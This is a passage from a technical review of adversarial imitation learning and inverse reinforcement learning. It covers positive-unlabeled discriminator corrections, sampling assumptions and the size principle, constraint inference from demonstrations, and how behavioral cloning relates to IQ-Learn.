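A true loss on failures can't be negative, but its estimate can. Suppose a neural network has memorized the demonstrations, so that it outputs 0.999 on each of them and 0.01 on each of the learner's samples. The estimated loss on failures is then 0.01 − 0.6 × 6.91, or about −4.1, and the network can lower it without limit by becoming still more confident about the demonstrations. Xu and Denil adopt a remedy that Kiryo and colleagues proposed in 2017, which is to stop the estimate from falling below a floor:

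η E_d[−log h] + max(−β, E_q[−log(1 − h)] − η E_d[−log(1 − h)]).

Here β is zero or a positive tolerance for random variation between batches. If the difference falls below −β, the second term becomes constant and the learner's samples stop contributing to the gradient. The loss therefore stops training the discriminator to lower the learner's scores when it already separates the two sets too well. This formula follows the general version in the paper, whose version with logarithms swaps the two data sets inside the maximum.

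### What the correction assumes

The correction requires a value for η, which in imitation learning is unknown and changing. It should rise as the policy improves, and it depends on how many old attempts remain in the pool of samples. Xu and Denil acknowledge this but keep η fixed. Underestimating η does fairly little harm in the example. If the assumed share is 0.5 instead of 0.6, success still counts as a negative example with weight 0.1, but the best discriminator gives it 0.83. If the assumed share is 0.8, that weight becomes −0.2, and without the floor the loss has no minimum.

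The learner's successes must also be distributed like the demonstrations, which they are not in the four-route example. Drivers took A on 75 percent of trips and B on 25 percent, while a learner that chooses uniformly takes each of the four routes on 25 percent of its trips. If only A and B count as successes, η is 0.5. Subtracting half of the demonstrations should reduce the negative weight of both routes to 0, but it leaves A with 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125 and B with 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125.

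The correction removes false negatives only when they resemble what the demonstrators did. If C is also a good way to the airport, it keeps its full negative weight of 0.25, because there are no demonstrations of C to subtract.

### Robot manipulation from pixels

Xu and Denil tested the correction on three simulated tasks. In one, a standard benchmark, a two-legged figure walked forward. In the other two, a robot arm lifted a banana-shaped object or stacked a red cube on a blue one. The discriminator received only images, which contain many irrelevant details to overfit. The policy received a compact description of the scene, so that differences in performance would reflect the learned reward. A policy trained on the true reward produced 50 demonstrations each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. Xu and Denil ran each method five times.

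On the walking task, every method came close to the expert, so the correction brought no benefit. On the lifting task, the original GAIL overfitted from the start and never learned. A stronger version of GAIL, which used dropout and randomly cropped, flipped and recolored the images, did learn. The corrected method with the floor learned faster than this version and ended near the expert's level. On the stacking task, the stronger GAIL began to overfit after 10 million steps. The corrected method fell short of optimal performance but beat GAIL by a wide margin.

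They also checked directly for overfitting, using held-out demonstrations of the lifting task. As training went on, GAIL's discriminator continued to classify the training demonstrations as successes, but it classified fewer and fewer of the held-out ones that way. The corrected discriminator classified all the demonstrations in both sets as successes. Both discriminators correctly rejected a fixed set of failures. This is good evidence that GAIL's discriminator had memorized its demonstrations and that the correction prevented this on this task.

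The best value of η on the lifting task was 0.5. With lower values, the discriminator tended to classify everything as failure, and with higher values, everything as success. Xu and Denil chose this value by comparing the resulting policies, which a user without access to the true reward would have trouble doing.

### Following instructions in BabyAI

Żołna and colleagues measured the harm from false negatives more directly by removing them. They used BabyAI, a simulated grid world in which an agent follows written instructions such as "put the green ball next to the red key." Their discriminator read the instruction and the whole trajectory, and the policy received a reward only at the end. In the diagnostic version, which they call oracle filtering, they used the environment's true reward to identify the agent's successful episodes and deleted these from the negative examples. The policy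 never received the true reward.

They first found how many demonstrations behavioral cloning needed to succeed on more than 99 percent of episodes, then repeated the experiment with one eighth and one sixty-fourth as many. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three runs, for the largest and smallest sets.

| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioral cloning | GAIL | GAIL with successes removed | Fake instructions |
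|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 1,950 | 67.3 | 52.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| Go to an object | 125,000 | 99.9 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Pick up an object by location | 5,530 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 98.2 | 96.5 |
| Pick up an object by location | 354,000 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| Put one object next to another | 3,900 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 66.7 | 98.2 |
| Put one object next to another | 250,000 | 99.9 | 94.9 | 97.4 | 99.3 |

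Removing the successes helped in every case. The paper reports a saving of at least an order of magnitude over behavioral cloning, but this counts only demonstrations, not the agent's own practice. With successes removed, GAIL passed 99 percent on the first two tasks with one eighth of the demonstrations that cloning needed, and on the first task one sixty-fourth was enough. On the third task it never reached 99 percent.

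The benefit depended heavily on the amount of data. On the first task, removing successes raised GAIL's success rate by 47 percentage points with 1,950 demonstrations but by only 1 point with 125,000. Yet false negatives must have been most common with 125,000 demonstrations, where plain GAIL succeeded on 98.7 percent of episodes. If the wrong labels were harmful in themselves, they should have done the most harm there.

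Oracle filtering removes wrong labels. Because every remaining negative is a real failure, the discriminator also learns indirectly from the true reward, which an imitation learner doesn't normally have. The gains in the table combine both effects.

The last column shows a method that works without the true reward. It pairs one of the agent's trajectories with a different, randomly chosen instruction. A trajectory that correctly puts the green ball next to the red key is almost certainly a failure if the instruction was to pick up a box. The discriminator learns to distinguish these mismatched pairs from demonstrations with their correct instructions, so even a perfect agent produces very few false negatives.

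A discriminator could exploit this by detecting, for example, that the fake instruction mentions an object missing from the room. The researchers therefore added a second classifier, trained to distinguish complete demonstrations from ones cut off before the end, and averaged the two rewards. On the third task, with the smallest set of demonstrations, the second classifier raised the success rate from 91.4 to 98.2 percent. Oracle filtering, which has no false negatives, reached only 66.7 percent. The fake instructions must therefore also help in another way, probably by forcing the discriminator to connect the instruction with the behavior.

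Another variant reintroduced some false negatives by replacing the second classifier with an ordinary discriminator, which ignored the instruction and treated all the agent's trajectories as negatives. On the third task, this lowered the success rate from 91.4 to 59.4 percent with the smallest set of demonstrations. With the full set, the success rate was slightly higher with the discriminator (99.5 percent) than with the second classifier (99.1 percent).

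### The reply from the matching view

From the matching view, it is no defect that the score of success falls during training, because the scores should be equal once the learner matches the demonstrators. In the ideal case, the corrected discriminator ends in the same place. A trajectory enters the corrected loss with weight ηd as a positive and q − ηd as a negative. As long as the second weight isn't negative, the best output is

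h = ηd/q,

compared with d/(d + q) for the ordinary discriminator. Both expressions rise with d/q, so both discriminators rank trajectories in the same order. When the learner matches the demonstrators, both give every trajectory the same score, η in one case and ½ in the other. With unlimited data, the correction changes the size of the rewards but not which trajectory gets the higher one.

The formula also explains why the share of the learner's samples that Xu and Denil's discriminator classified as successes rose during training and ended near 0.5. The average of ηd/q over the learner's samples is η by construction, so a discriminator trained with η = 0.5 would tend toward 0.5 whatever the true success rate was, although Xu and Denil present the result as a correct estimate of the positive share.

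On this account, the harm comes from finite data and flexible classifiers. The BabyAI results fit this explanation well, since false negatives did serious damage only when demonstrations were scarce. If so, anything that prevents the discriminator from memorizing demonstrations should also help, even if it doesn't treat the learner's samples as unlabeled.

### Regularizing the discriminator

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, tested this by training more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, with more than 50 design choices varied at random. Seven of the options were ways of regularizing the discriminator, including the PU loss. The most important alternatives were:

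- Spectral normalization rescales each layer's weights so that a small change in the input can't cause a large change in the output.
- A gradient penalty adds a cost when the output changes too steeply between demonstrations and the learner's samples.
- Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training.
- Weight decay keeps the weights small.

Spectral normalization did best overall, and the other three were only slightly worse. The PU loss did less well, about the same as no regularization. Part of the gap arose because the PU loss needed a much lower learning rate than the researchers usually sampled. However, choosing the best values for each regularizer's own settings did not change their order. On the four easiest tasks, no regularizer made much difference, which agrees with Xu and Denil's result for walking.

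The exceptions were two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand, where the PU loss did better than spectral normalization. Two tasks are not many, but the result has a plausible explanation. People ended each demonstration when they considered the task complete, whereas every episode of the learner lasted exactly 200 steps. Orsini and colleagues note that the learner may have been unable to match the human distribution exactly. Some difference between the two sets was therefore real, and more data would only have increased the discriminator's confidence in separating them.

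The reply based on the matching view does not cover cases where the demonstrations and the learner's samples differ in a way that is unrelated to the task and that the learner can't change. In these cases, even a perfect discriminator will penalize the learner's successes. Xu and Denil deliberately created such a difference by changing the shapes of irrelevant objects between the demonstrations and the learner's environment. The corrected method again outperformed GAIL. The derivation can't explain this result, because none of the learner's successes looked like a demonstration. The floor in the loss might explain it, since it limits how far the discriminator can separate the two sets. But Orsini and colleagues found that the floor helped on the walking and running tasks and hurt on the hand tasks, so it is not a reliable remedy.

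A discriminator can also be stable and still give a poor reward. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on the table game Klask, trained GAIL with several measures to keep the discriminator from becoming too accurate. Its accuracy stayed between 55 and 60 percent, and it learned something relevant, since its score rose steadily as the player got closer to the ball. But the policy drifted passively toward the center and scored only 1.14 goals for each one it conceded, compared with 1.05 for behavioral cloning. One possible reason is that the discriminator could separate expert and learner by the size of their actions alone. *TAD* (2026), on robot policies that act on images and instructions, similarly distinguishes the learned reward from the intended task when discriminator accuracy and task success diverge.

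*Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) still describes careful regularization as a requirement of adversarial methods, especially when they reuse samples from earlier policies.

### Later tests of the correction

The correction is better justified when the unlabeled data come from a fixed archive. In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) used 8,000 recorded episodes for each of four robot-arm tasks. About a quarter of the episodes were successful, and a small sample of these served as demonstrations. The researchers trained a discriminator on the archive and used its output as the reward for training a policy without further interaction. Their baseline already used altered images and a data split to limit overfitting.

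Adding the PU correction raised the average return from 173 to 214 on a sliding task and from 232 to 257 on a stacking task. A policy trained on the true rewards scored 312 and 300. With neither the correction nor an alternative constraint on the discriminator, returns fell on three of the four tasks. The alternative prevented the discriminator from using the first ten observations of an episode, before the robot had done anything meaningful. It scored 224 on sliding but only 178 on stacking. The correction therefore did more than provide general regularization, although each result rests on three runs. η was set to 0.5, about twice the actual success rate, so an accurate estimate of the failure loss can't fully explain the improvement.

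In *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023) reported mixed results for PU learning on simulated robots. Performance dropped significantly in some settings when they removed it, but the choice between two PU procedures mattered less than the method for turning the scores into a policy. It was also crucial to limit how steeply the discriminator's output could change, because without that limit the discriminator severely overfitted even with PU learning. The results were insensitive to η, which they set to 0.2 although expert trajectories made up less than 5 percent of the unlabeled data in one set of experiments.

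The PU correction helps little when the demonstrations themselves are unreliable. Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, mixed good and bad demonstrations for three simulated robots and found that GAIL with the correction did about as well as plain GAIL, and sometimes worse. The correction still treats every demonstration as a success, so the learner imitates the bad ones too. Wang, Du and Xu then reversed the roles, treating the demonstrations as the unlabeled mixture, and this method did better than plain GAIL on all three robots.

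*Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) still uses the version with the floor on recorded data, because labeling all the unlabeled data as negative would penalize the positive examples in it. However, Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2025) report in *Noisy-Pair Robust Representation Alignment for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* that the best PU classifiers still do substantially worse than fully supervised ones on complex data, with a gap of 14.26 percent on one standard image dataset. The gap is largest when there is no prior estimate of quantities such as the positive share, as is usually the case in imitation learning.

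*Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models without the subtraction. A large model answers each prompt once, which provides the positive example. A small model then generates several answers, which count as unlabeled because some may be correct in a different way. The small model scores each of its answers using the large model's answer as a reference, and training raises the probability of the better ones. In writing, mathematics and image captioning, the method outperformed supervised fine-tuning and two other ways of learning from the large model. These comparisons change several things at once, so they don't isolate the benefit of treating the answers as unlabeled. The method relies on the small model to give high scores to correct answers that look different from the reference,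 but it needs no value for η and doesn't assume that correct answers are distributed like the large model's.

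## When absence from the demonstrations is evidence

In all four views, a route's absence from the demonstrations counts against it. Whether this is justified depends on how the demonstrations came about, which the demonstrations do not record.

### Strong and weak sampling

Psychologists who study how people generalize from examples distinguish two assumptions. Under strong sampling, the examples come from the behavior the learner wants to describe. A log of taxi trips fits if the drivers chose their own routes. Under weak sampling, something unrelated to the behavior selects the examples, and the learner then finds out that they are acceptable. For example, a researcher might pick routes off a map and ask a driver about each one.

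Suppose four routes, A to D, have equal rewards, and all five demonstrations use A or B. One hypothesis is that C and D are off limits, and the other is that no route is. If the drivers chose the routes, each demonstration had a probability of ½ under the first hypothesis and ¼ under the second, so the five together are 2⁵ = 32 times as likely if C and D are off limits. If the researcher picked the routes, the picks did not depend on what is off limits, and the drivers would have approved of A and B in either case. The likelihood ratio is then 1, however many routes the researcher picks.

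The maximum-entropy likelihood assumes strong sampling, because it treats each demonstration as a draw from the model. Z is 4 with all four routes open and 2 without C and D, so the factor of 32 over five trips is (4/2)⁵. The absence of C and D from the demonstrations is evidence only because the model assumes that drivers would sometimes have taken those routes if they could. Given that assumption, the five trips determine how strong the evidence is, but they cannot confirm the assumption.

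Real data sets can be hard to classify. If the researcher samples routes uniformly from the whole map and discards the ones the driver rejects, the remaining routes are a random sample of acceptable ones, and strong sampling holds again. If an engineer records only the demonstrations that are easy to set up, the difficult ones are missing because they were inconvenient to record.

A ratio of 32 also has to be multiplied by the prior odds. If the odds that C and D are off limits were 1 to 100 before the trips, they are 32 to 100 afterward, a probability of only 24 percent.

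### The size principle

If a hypothesis permits n equally likely examples, each has probability 1/n. This gives the size principle, which says that among hypotheses that fit the data, smaller ones make the data more probable, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. In maximum-entropy IRL, the size of a hypothesis is Z, which counts each trajectory in proportion to its exponentiated reward. If C and D had exponentiated rewards of 0.1 instead of 1, ruling them out would lower Z only from 2.2 to 2, and the likelihood ratio after five trips would be 1.6, because drivers with a free choice would rarely take those routes.

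In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019) tried both sampling assumptions on the same data. Their learner inferred a task's rules, such as conditions that must always hold and steps that must come in a certain order. One version of the likelihood followed the size principle, which they credit to Tenenbaum, so each additional condition in a rule doubled the probability of every demonstration that satisfied the rule. The other version depended only on whether the demonstrations satisfied the rule.

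In a simulated task, an agent had to visit four places in a fixed order while avoiding threats. Inference was better at recovering the complete rule when it used the size principle. Without the principle, it favored simple, uninformative rules that every demonstration satisfied, and more demonstrations did not narrow down the candidates.

The size principle produced an error on a real task. Six people set a dinner table a total of 71 times while a motion-capture system tracked the tableware. The true rule required only that the large plate go down before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl. From all 71 demonstrations, the most probable rule the learner inferred also required the fork to go down before the spoon. People had violated this extra condition only four times. Shah and colleagues had set the penalty so that one violation would cancel about four compliant demonstrations,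 so four violations were far too few to outweigh the other 67 demonstrations. Their likelihood assumes that people who don't care about a condition will satisfy it half the time, so the learner treats a common habit as a rule.

### Inferring constraints when the reward is known

The size principle has its clearest use in constraint inference, where the learner already knows the reward and wants to find out what is off limits. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the maximum-entropy model. If C is a set of forbidden states and actions, the probability of N demonstrations is

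exp(r(τ₁)) × … × exp(r(τ_N)) / Z(C)ᴺ

if all of them obey C, and zero otherwise. Here Z(C) sums only over the trajectories that C permits. Since the numerator does not depend on C, the likeliest constraint set is the one that leaves the smallest Z while keeping every demonstration possible.

Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, write the same quantity as

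Z(C) = Z · (1 − Φ(C)),

where Φ(C) is the probability that a demonstrator who did not know about the constraint would violate it. The learner thus looks for the constraint that unconstrained demonstrators would have violated most often and that the actual demonstrators never violated.

Without further limits, this rule leads to the absurd result of forbidding everything that does not appear in the demonstrations, since that always gives the smallest Z. Scobee and Sastry therefore consider simple constraints, each of which forbids a single state, action or feature. At each step they add the constraint that removes the most remaining probability, and they stop when the fit improves by less than a set threshold. They prove a limit on how far this method can fall short of the best set of the same size. For example, the first three constraints it selects remove at least 70 percent as much probability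 as the best possible three.

They measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrations and the model, which depends on each trajectory's share of the demonstrations but not on the number of demonstrations. Five trips and 500 trips with the same shares therefore lead to the same constraints, even though the likelihood ratio against C and D is 2⁵ for five trips and 2⁵⁰⁰ for 500. In their simulations, a low threshold with fewer than ten demonstrations produced a close fit but many false constraints.

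Those simulations used a 9-by-9 grid in which a traveler crosses from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, preferring short paths. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly found constraints on features, actions and states, but it missed others, including a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. A traveler heading right would almost never make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations did not count as evidence of a ban.

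Scobee and Sastry then divided a floor into cells one foot square and recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on it. They had learned the reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle of the floor. It did not mark every cell that the obstacle covered, because marking some of them already made visits to the others unlikely. It also marked three cells that were free. Lowering the threshold would have found more of the obstacle but risked adding more false constraints.

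This inference is better supported than most because the expected frequency comes from the earlier walks, which show how often people enter the middle of the floor when nothing is in the way. In ordinary IRL, the learner has to infer both the reward and the expected frequencies from the same demonstrations.

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to continuous movements with a neural network ζ(s, a), which should output 1 for permitted actions and 0 for forbidden ones. Its gradient has a familiar form:

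(average of ∇log ζ over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇log ζ over the learner's samples).

The samples come from a policy that pursues the known reward under the current constraints. Anwar and colleagues give the example of two bridges, the shorter of which has a lion on it. The expert takes the long bridge, but the simulator does not include the lion, so the learner takes the short one. The network then learns to forbid the short bridge, and a penalty discourages it from forbidding more than necessary.

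### Inferring the rules of a task

Some rules concern the order of events and cannot be expressed as a list of forbidden states. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) describe a robot that must recharge without touching lava and, if it has stepped in water, must dry off before recharging. They treat a rule as a yes-or-no reward for the whole trajectory and apply the maximum-entropy principle. For n demonstrations, the log-likelihood of a rule, apart from terms that are the same for all rules, is approximately

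n [ p log(p/u) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − u)) ],

where p is the share of demonstrations that satisfy the rule and u is the probability that random actions satisfy it. They also require p to be at least u, on the assumption that demonstrators do no worse than chance.

If every demonstration satisfies the rule, the expression reduces to n log(1/u). Random choices among the four routes satisfy the rule "take A or B" half the time, so u = 1/2, and five demonstrations that satisfy the rule again favor it by a factor of 2⁵ = 32 over a rule that permits everything. Unlike constraint inference, this method tolerates occasional violations of the rule, since p can be less than 1.

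In the experiment, the robot started with the rules that it must recharge and avoid lava. It received five demonstrations and a list of 930 candidate rules. The algorithm found the exact missing rule, which was about drying off, after computing u for only 172 of the candidates. An ordinary maximum-entropy reward did badly even on the simpler task of recharging and avoiding lava. When the researchers removed one recharging tile, the path with the highest reward went through the lava.

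The result is impressive for five demonstrations, but the list contained the right answer. Random actions are also a generous baseline. Purposeful behavior differs from random behavior in many ways that nobody intends as rules, such as moving in fairly straight lines, and a longer list might have included some of these.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also prove that when rules are nested and the demonstrations satisfy all of them, the narrowest rule always scores highest. The size principle thus solves the problem of Gold's nested languages, but it creates a risk that the learner will choose too narrow a rule. The narrowest possible rule permits only the recorded demonstrations, and the learner will select it unless it is left out of the candidates.

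### How many demonstrations are enough

Clark and Lappin ask what would justify a child in treating a missing sentence as ungrammatical. Nothing would if a grammatical sentence could have any probability above zero, because failing to hear it in n examples suggests only that its probability is below about 1/n, not that it is zero. The child needs a positive lower bound on the probability the sentence would have if it were grammatical, and this bound can differ from sentence to sentence. As Clark and Lappin stress, absence then gives the child evidence only about sentences that would be frequent if they were grammatical.

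For a reward learner, suppose that drivers would take an acceptable route with probability at least e. The chance that the route is missing from n independent trips is then at most

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.05 and n = 60, this is about 0.046, so chance is a poor explanation for the route's absence. Reaching the same confidence requires about 300 observed trips for a route drivers would take on 1 percent of trips, and about 3,000 for one they would take on 0.1 percent.

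These figures apply to a single route chosen in advance. If there are 20 acceptable routes and drivers take each on 5 percent of trips, then on average 20 × 0.046, or about 0.9, will be missing after 60 trips. A learner that checks all 20 and rejects the missing ones will therefore reject about one acceptable route on average. Keeping the chance of any such error below 5 percent takes about 117 trips.

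In a real city, e is tiny for almost every complete route. But left turns and highway driving occur on many routes, so their absence can be informative after a few dozen trips. This is why it makes sense for Scobee and Sastry to look for constraints on states, actions and features instead of whole trajectories.

The formula also requires the trips to be independent. Sixty trips by one commuter who drives the same way every morning are closer to one observation than to sixty. Clark and Lappin acknowledge a similar problem with speech, where one sentence often depends on the one before. They point out that strict independence is not essential as long as observed frequencies settle quickly near the true probabilities.

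They also allow for mistakes in the data. Children sometimes hear ungrammatical sentences, so hearing a form once does not prove it is grammatical. Scobee and Sastry's method tolerates less error, because a single demonstration that violates a constraint rules that constraint out.

### Do people make the inference?

Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, tested whether people treat absence as evidence only when the sampling justifies it. They taught adults an invented language with three-word sentences, four verbs and three possible word orders. One verb appeared 18 times in one order and never in a second. The researchers then examined whether participants would accept the verb in that second order.

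Both groups received the same sentences and the same information about which were grammatical. In the strong-sampling group, an adult character spoke the grammatical sentences and a child character spoke the ungrammatical ones, so participants could assume that the grammatical sentences reflected how a speaker uses the language. In the weak-sampling group, participants guessed whether each sentence was grammatical and then received feedback, so they had no reason to think a speaker had chosen the sentences.

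The first experiment had 22 participants. Most of the strong-sampling group rejected the missing form, while a majority of the weak-sampling group accepted it. The difference was statistically significant, and it appeared again with 50 participants and an additional verb that allowed two word orders, and again with 80 participants in a language where the rule concerned contractions.

In the first two experiments, participants also described scenes in the new language, and both groups rarely used the missing form. In the first experiment, the weak-sampling group used it in only 20 percent of their sentences with that verb, although most of them considered it grammatical. They had evidently taken only the first of Clark and Lappin's two steps, noticing that the form was rare without concluding that it was wrong.

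The strong-sampling group was also stricter in general. In the first experiment, it accepted the two correct orders of a fully flexible verb only 68 and 72 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent in the other group. General strictness does not explain the whole effect, because the gap was larger for the missing form than for other sentences. However, the strong-sampling group had heard sentences marked as ungrammatical, which may have made its members more willing to reject sentences. When Hsu and Griffiths left out the marked sentences, they found the same difference, but it was only marginally significant. They did not test children.

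Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found a weaker pattern in a different kind of reasoning. People followed the size principle more often when the task made strong sampling explicit, but not consistently. People therefore seem able to adjust the inference to the source of the examples, if imperfectly. The standard maximum-entropy likelihood instead treats any set of demonstrations as a strong sample.

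### Options the demonstrator never had

If a road was closed, or the drivers did not know about it, the sum in Z should leave out routes that use it, even when the drivers chose their own routes. Otherwise the road's inferred reward falls for a reason unrelated to the drivers' preferences.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) illustrates this with a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shopper has not noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

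To measure the damage, they simulated people crossing grids that contained lava. Each simulated person chose the best path from a limited set, and the robot inferred the reward while assuming a different set. In most cases the error did not change what the robot did. Assuming too many options hurt in some cases and helped in others. When the person would have made the same choice from either set, these effects were exactly opposite to those of assuming too few options, so the two kinds of error canceled on average.

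The serious failures occurred when the set of paths available to the person only partly overlapped with the set the robot assumed, and the best path was not available to the person. The loss could then be ten times as large as in related cases. In the extreme, the person's best available path is the worst in the robot's assumed set, and the robot learns the opposite of the true reward.

In a more realistic test, people considered only paths ending at the goal, because they took the word "goal" to mean the end of the task. Every such path in this grid was long and crossed lava. The robot assumed they had also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. Its beliefs about the reward became badly wrong. The goal was worth 2, and the robot earned 0.67 less than one that knew which paths the people had considered.

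Constraint inference avoids part of this problem because it does not need to determine why an option is missing. Scobee and Sastry count both prohibited and impossible behavior as constraints. In their example, a car never exceeds 100 kilometers per hour because of the speed limit and never accelerates beyond a certain rate because its engine is too weak. Copying both limits is harmless for an identical car. A car with a stronger engine should keep only the speed limit, but the demonstrations do not show which limit comes from the law and which from the engine.

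### Assumptions about the demonstrator's rationality

How often drivers would take an inferior route depends on how carefully they choose. Many models represent this care with a number β and set the probability of a trajectory τ proportional to exp(β·r(τ)). At β = 0 all trajectories are equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of choosing one with the highest reward approaches 1.

Suppose that routes A and B have a reward of 0 while C and D have a reward of −1, and that the learner knows this. Five trips on A or B then favor the hypothesis that C and D are off limits by a factor of 32 if β is 0, 4.8 if β is 1, and 1.03 if β is 5. Drivers with a high β rarely take C or D even when both are allowed, so the absence of those routes is almost no evidence of a ban. If the drivers' true β is 5 but the learner assumes 1, then after 20 such trips it will calculate a factor of more than 500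 in favor of a ban, when the correct factor is about 1.1.

If a demonstrator's errors are systematic, no value of β is right, because the model treats errors as random. A driver who always follows familiar streets makes the same mistake on every trip, so more data strengthen the wrong conclusion. Constraint inference is vulnerable to this because the reward is fixed and a constraint is the only available explanation for odd behavior. Stocking and colleagues observe that a large forbidden region can "explain away" more of a demonstrator's poor choices than a small one, and they recommend comparing regions of equal size.

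### Rewards that differ only where nobody goes

Some questions about the reward can't be answered even with a correct model and unlimited demonstrations. Clark and Lappin note that if two languages could produce exactly the same distribution of sentences, no learner could distinguish them using sentences alone. They assume that this never happens in language learning, but it is common in IRL because rewards can differ in states that the demonstrators never reach.

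With a limited number of demonstrations, the problem extends to states that the demonstrators could reach but almost never do. If routes A and B have a reward of 0 and route D has a reward of −5, drivers take D on about one trip in 300. If D's reward is −50, they effectively never take it. Sixty trips without D are only 1.2 times as likely with a reward of −50 as with −5. The absence of D is good evidence that its reward is well below that of A and B, but it hardly distinguishes an inconvenient route from a catastrophic one. This matters if A and B close and a planner has to choose between D and another poor route.

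### Examples marked as bad

Direct negative evidence avoids some of these difficulties. If a driver reports that route D is dangerous, one trustworthy report is enough, however often drivers would otherwise have taken D. The sampling assumption also matters less, because the learner no longer has to infer anything from missing demonstrations. In 2016, Shiarlis and colleagues proposed IRL from failure, which uses failed demonstrations alongside successful ones.

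Marked failures are also limited evidence, because a failure shows that the demonstrator violated at least one condition but not which one. It therefore does little to decide between rules that both exclude it. Under the likelihoods of Shah and colleagues, a successful demonstration that satisfies both a three-condition rule and a six-condition rule favors the longer rule by a factor of 8, while a failed demonstration that violates both favors the shorter rule by a factor of only 1.125.

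Avoiding bad behavior is also a less definite goal than copying good behavior. If all the bad demonstrations use route D, a learner can avoid D by taking A, B or C, and the demonstrations give no reason to prefer any of them. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025), which combines expert and undesirable demonstrations, warns that an explicit term for avoiding the undesirable ones can also make the optimization problem non-convex, so training may settle on a suboptimal solution. The paper's own method keeps the problem convex.

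Other methods rely more heavily on bad demonstrations. *UNIQ* (2024) works within the maximum-entropy framework but reverses the matching objective, maximizing the distance between the learner's state-action distribution and that of the undesirable demonstrations. In *No Experts, No Problem*, Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2025) study the case where no good demonstrations exist. They also start from the maximum-entropy principle, and add unlabeled data of unknown quality to make training practical. They report that their method consistently outperformed the best existing ones on standard benchmarks. Bad demonstrations can therefore support useful learning without an expert, although this result does not show how much a bad demonstration is worth compared with a good one.

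Marked failures also cover only what somebody has already tried. For behavior that appears in no recording, Gleave and Toyer point to a person's comparisons between pairs of trajectories as another source of evidence. The learner can choose which trajectories to compare, including ones through the neighborhood that no taxi entered, but each comparison takes some of the person's time and attention.

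## Whether contrast with the learner's own behavior helps

A person has to mark failures, but a learner can generate samples of its own behavior without help. Adversarial methods use millions of these samples, while behavioral cloning uses none. The samples are worth generating only if they add something that the demonstrations lack, and generating them takes more work if the learner has to keep replacing them as it improves.

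### The normalizer inside behavioral cloning

Cloning appears to learn from positive examples alone, but it has a normalizer too. In each state s, a typical cloned policy gives every action a score Q(s, a) and converts the scores into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)), summed over the actions a′.

Suppose that 75 percent of drivers turn left at a corner and 25 percent turn right, while the policy gives left, right and straight ahead each a probability of one third. The gradient is +0.42 for the left score, −0.08 for the right and −0.33 for straight ahead. Driving straight loses probability although nobody marked it as wrong. In the four-route example, where the whole trip is one choice, cloning and maximum-entropy IRL make the same updates.

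Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is also behavioral cloning. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, and the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one. Training therefore already lowers the probability of responses that the model produces more often than the demonstrators do. The same point follows from Goodfellow's result on self-contrastive estimation that, when a model is normalized, its own samples contribute nothing to the gradient on average.

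Cloning provides no evidence about states that the demonstrations never reach. If a car misses a turn and ends up on a street no driver used, the cloning loss has no term for that street, so the policy's choice there depends on how its network generalizes. A learner that practices will visit such streets, and a discriminator can give them a low score. The low score indicates that the policy has left the demonstrated behavior, but not what a demonstrator would do next.

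### IQ-Learn: the contrast from one value function

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, compute the contrast without a separate discriminator. They train a single function Q and derive everything else from it. The policy is the one above, the soft value is V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), and the reward is whatever makes Q consistent with the next state's value:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

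Maximum causal entropy IRL maximizes the demonstrators' average total reward minus the soft value of the starting state, which takes the place of log Z. After substituting for r, each step subtracts the value of the state that follows it, and the last term subtracts the value of the first state. Every state's value therefore appears exactly once, and the objective becomes

E_d[Σ γᵗ(Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ))] = E_d[Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ)].

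The right-hand side is the log-likelihood that behavioral cloning maximizes, apart from the discount. If Q can be any function and the reward is unrestricted, maximum-entropy IRL is the same as behavioral cloning, and the learner's samples add nothing.

A difference appears only when something restricts the reward. The taxi study computed the reward from only 22 counts, so what the drivers did on one street affected the reward of similar streets. IQ-Learn penalizes large rewards, for example in proportion to r². Adding a constant to all of a state's Q-values changes the implied rewards without changing a cloned policy, so the penalty makes each state's values depend on those of neighboring states.

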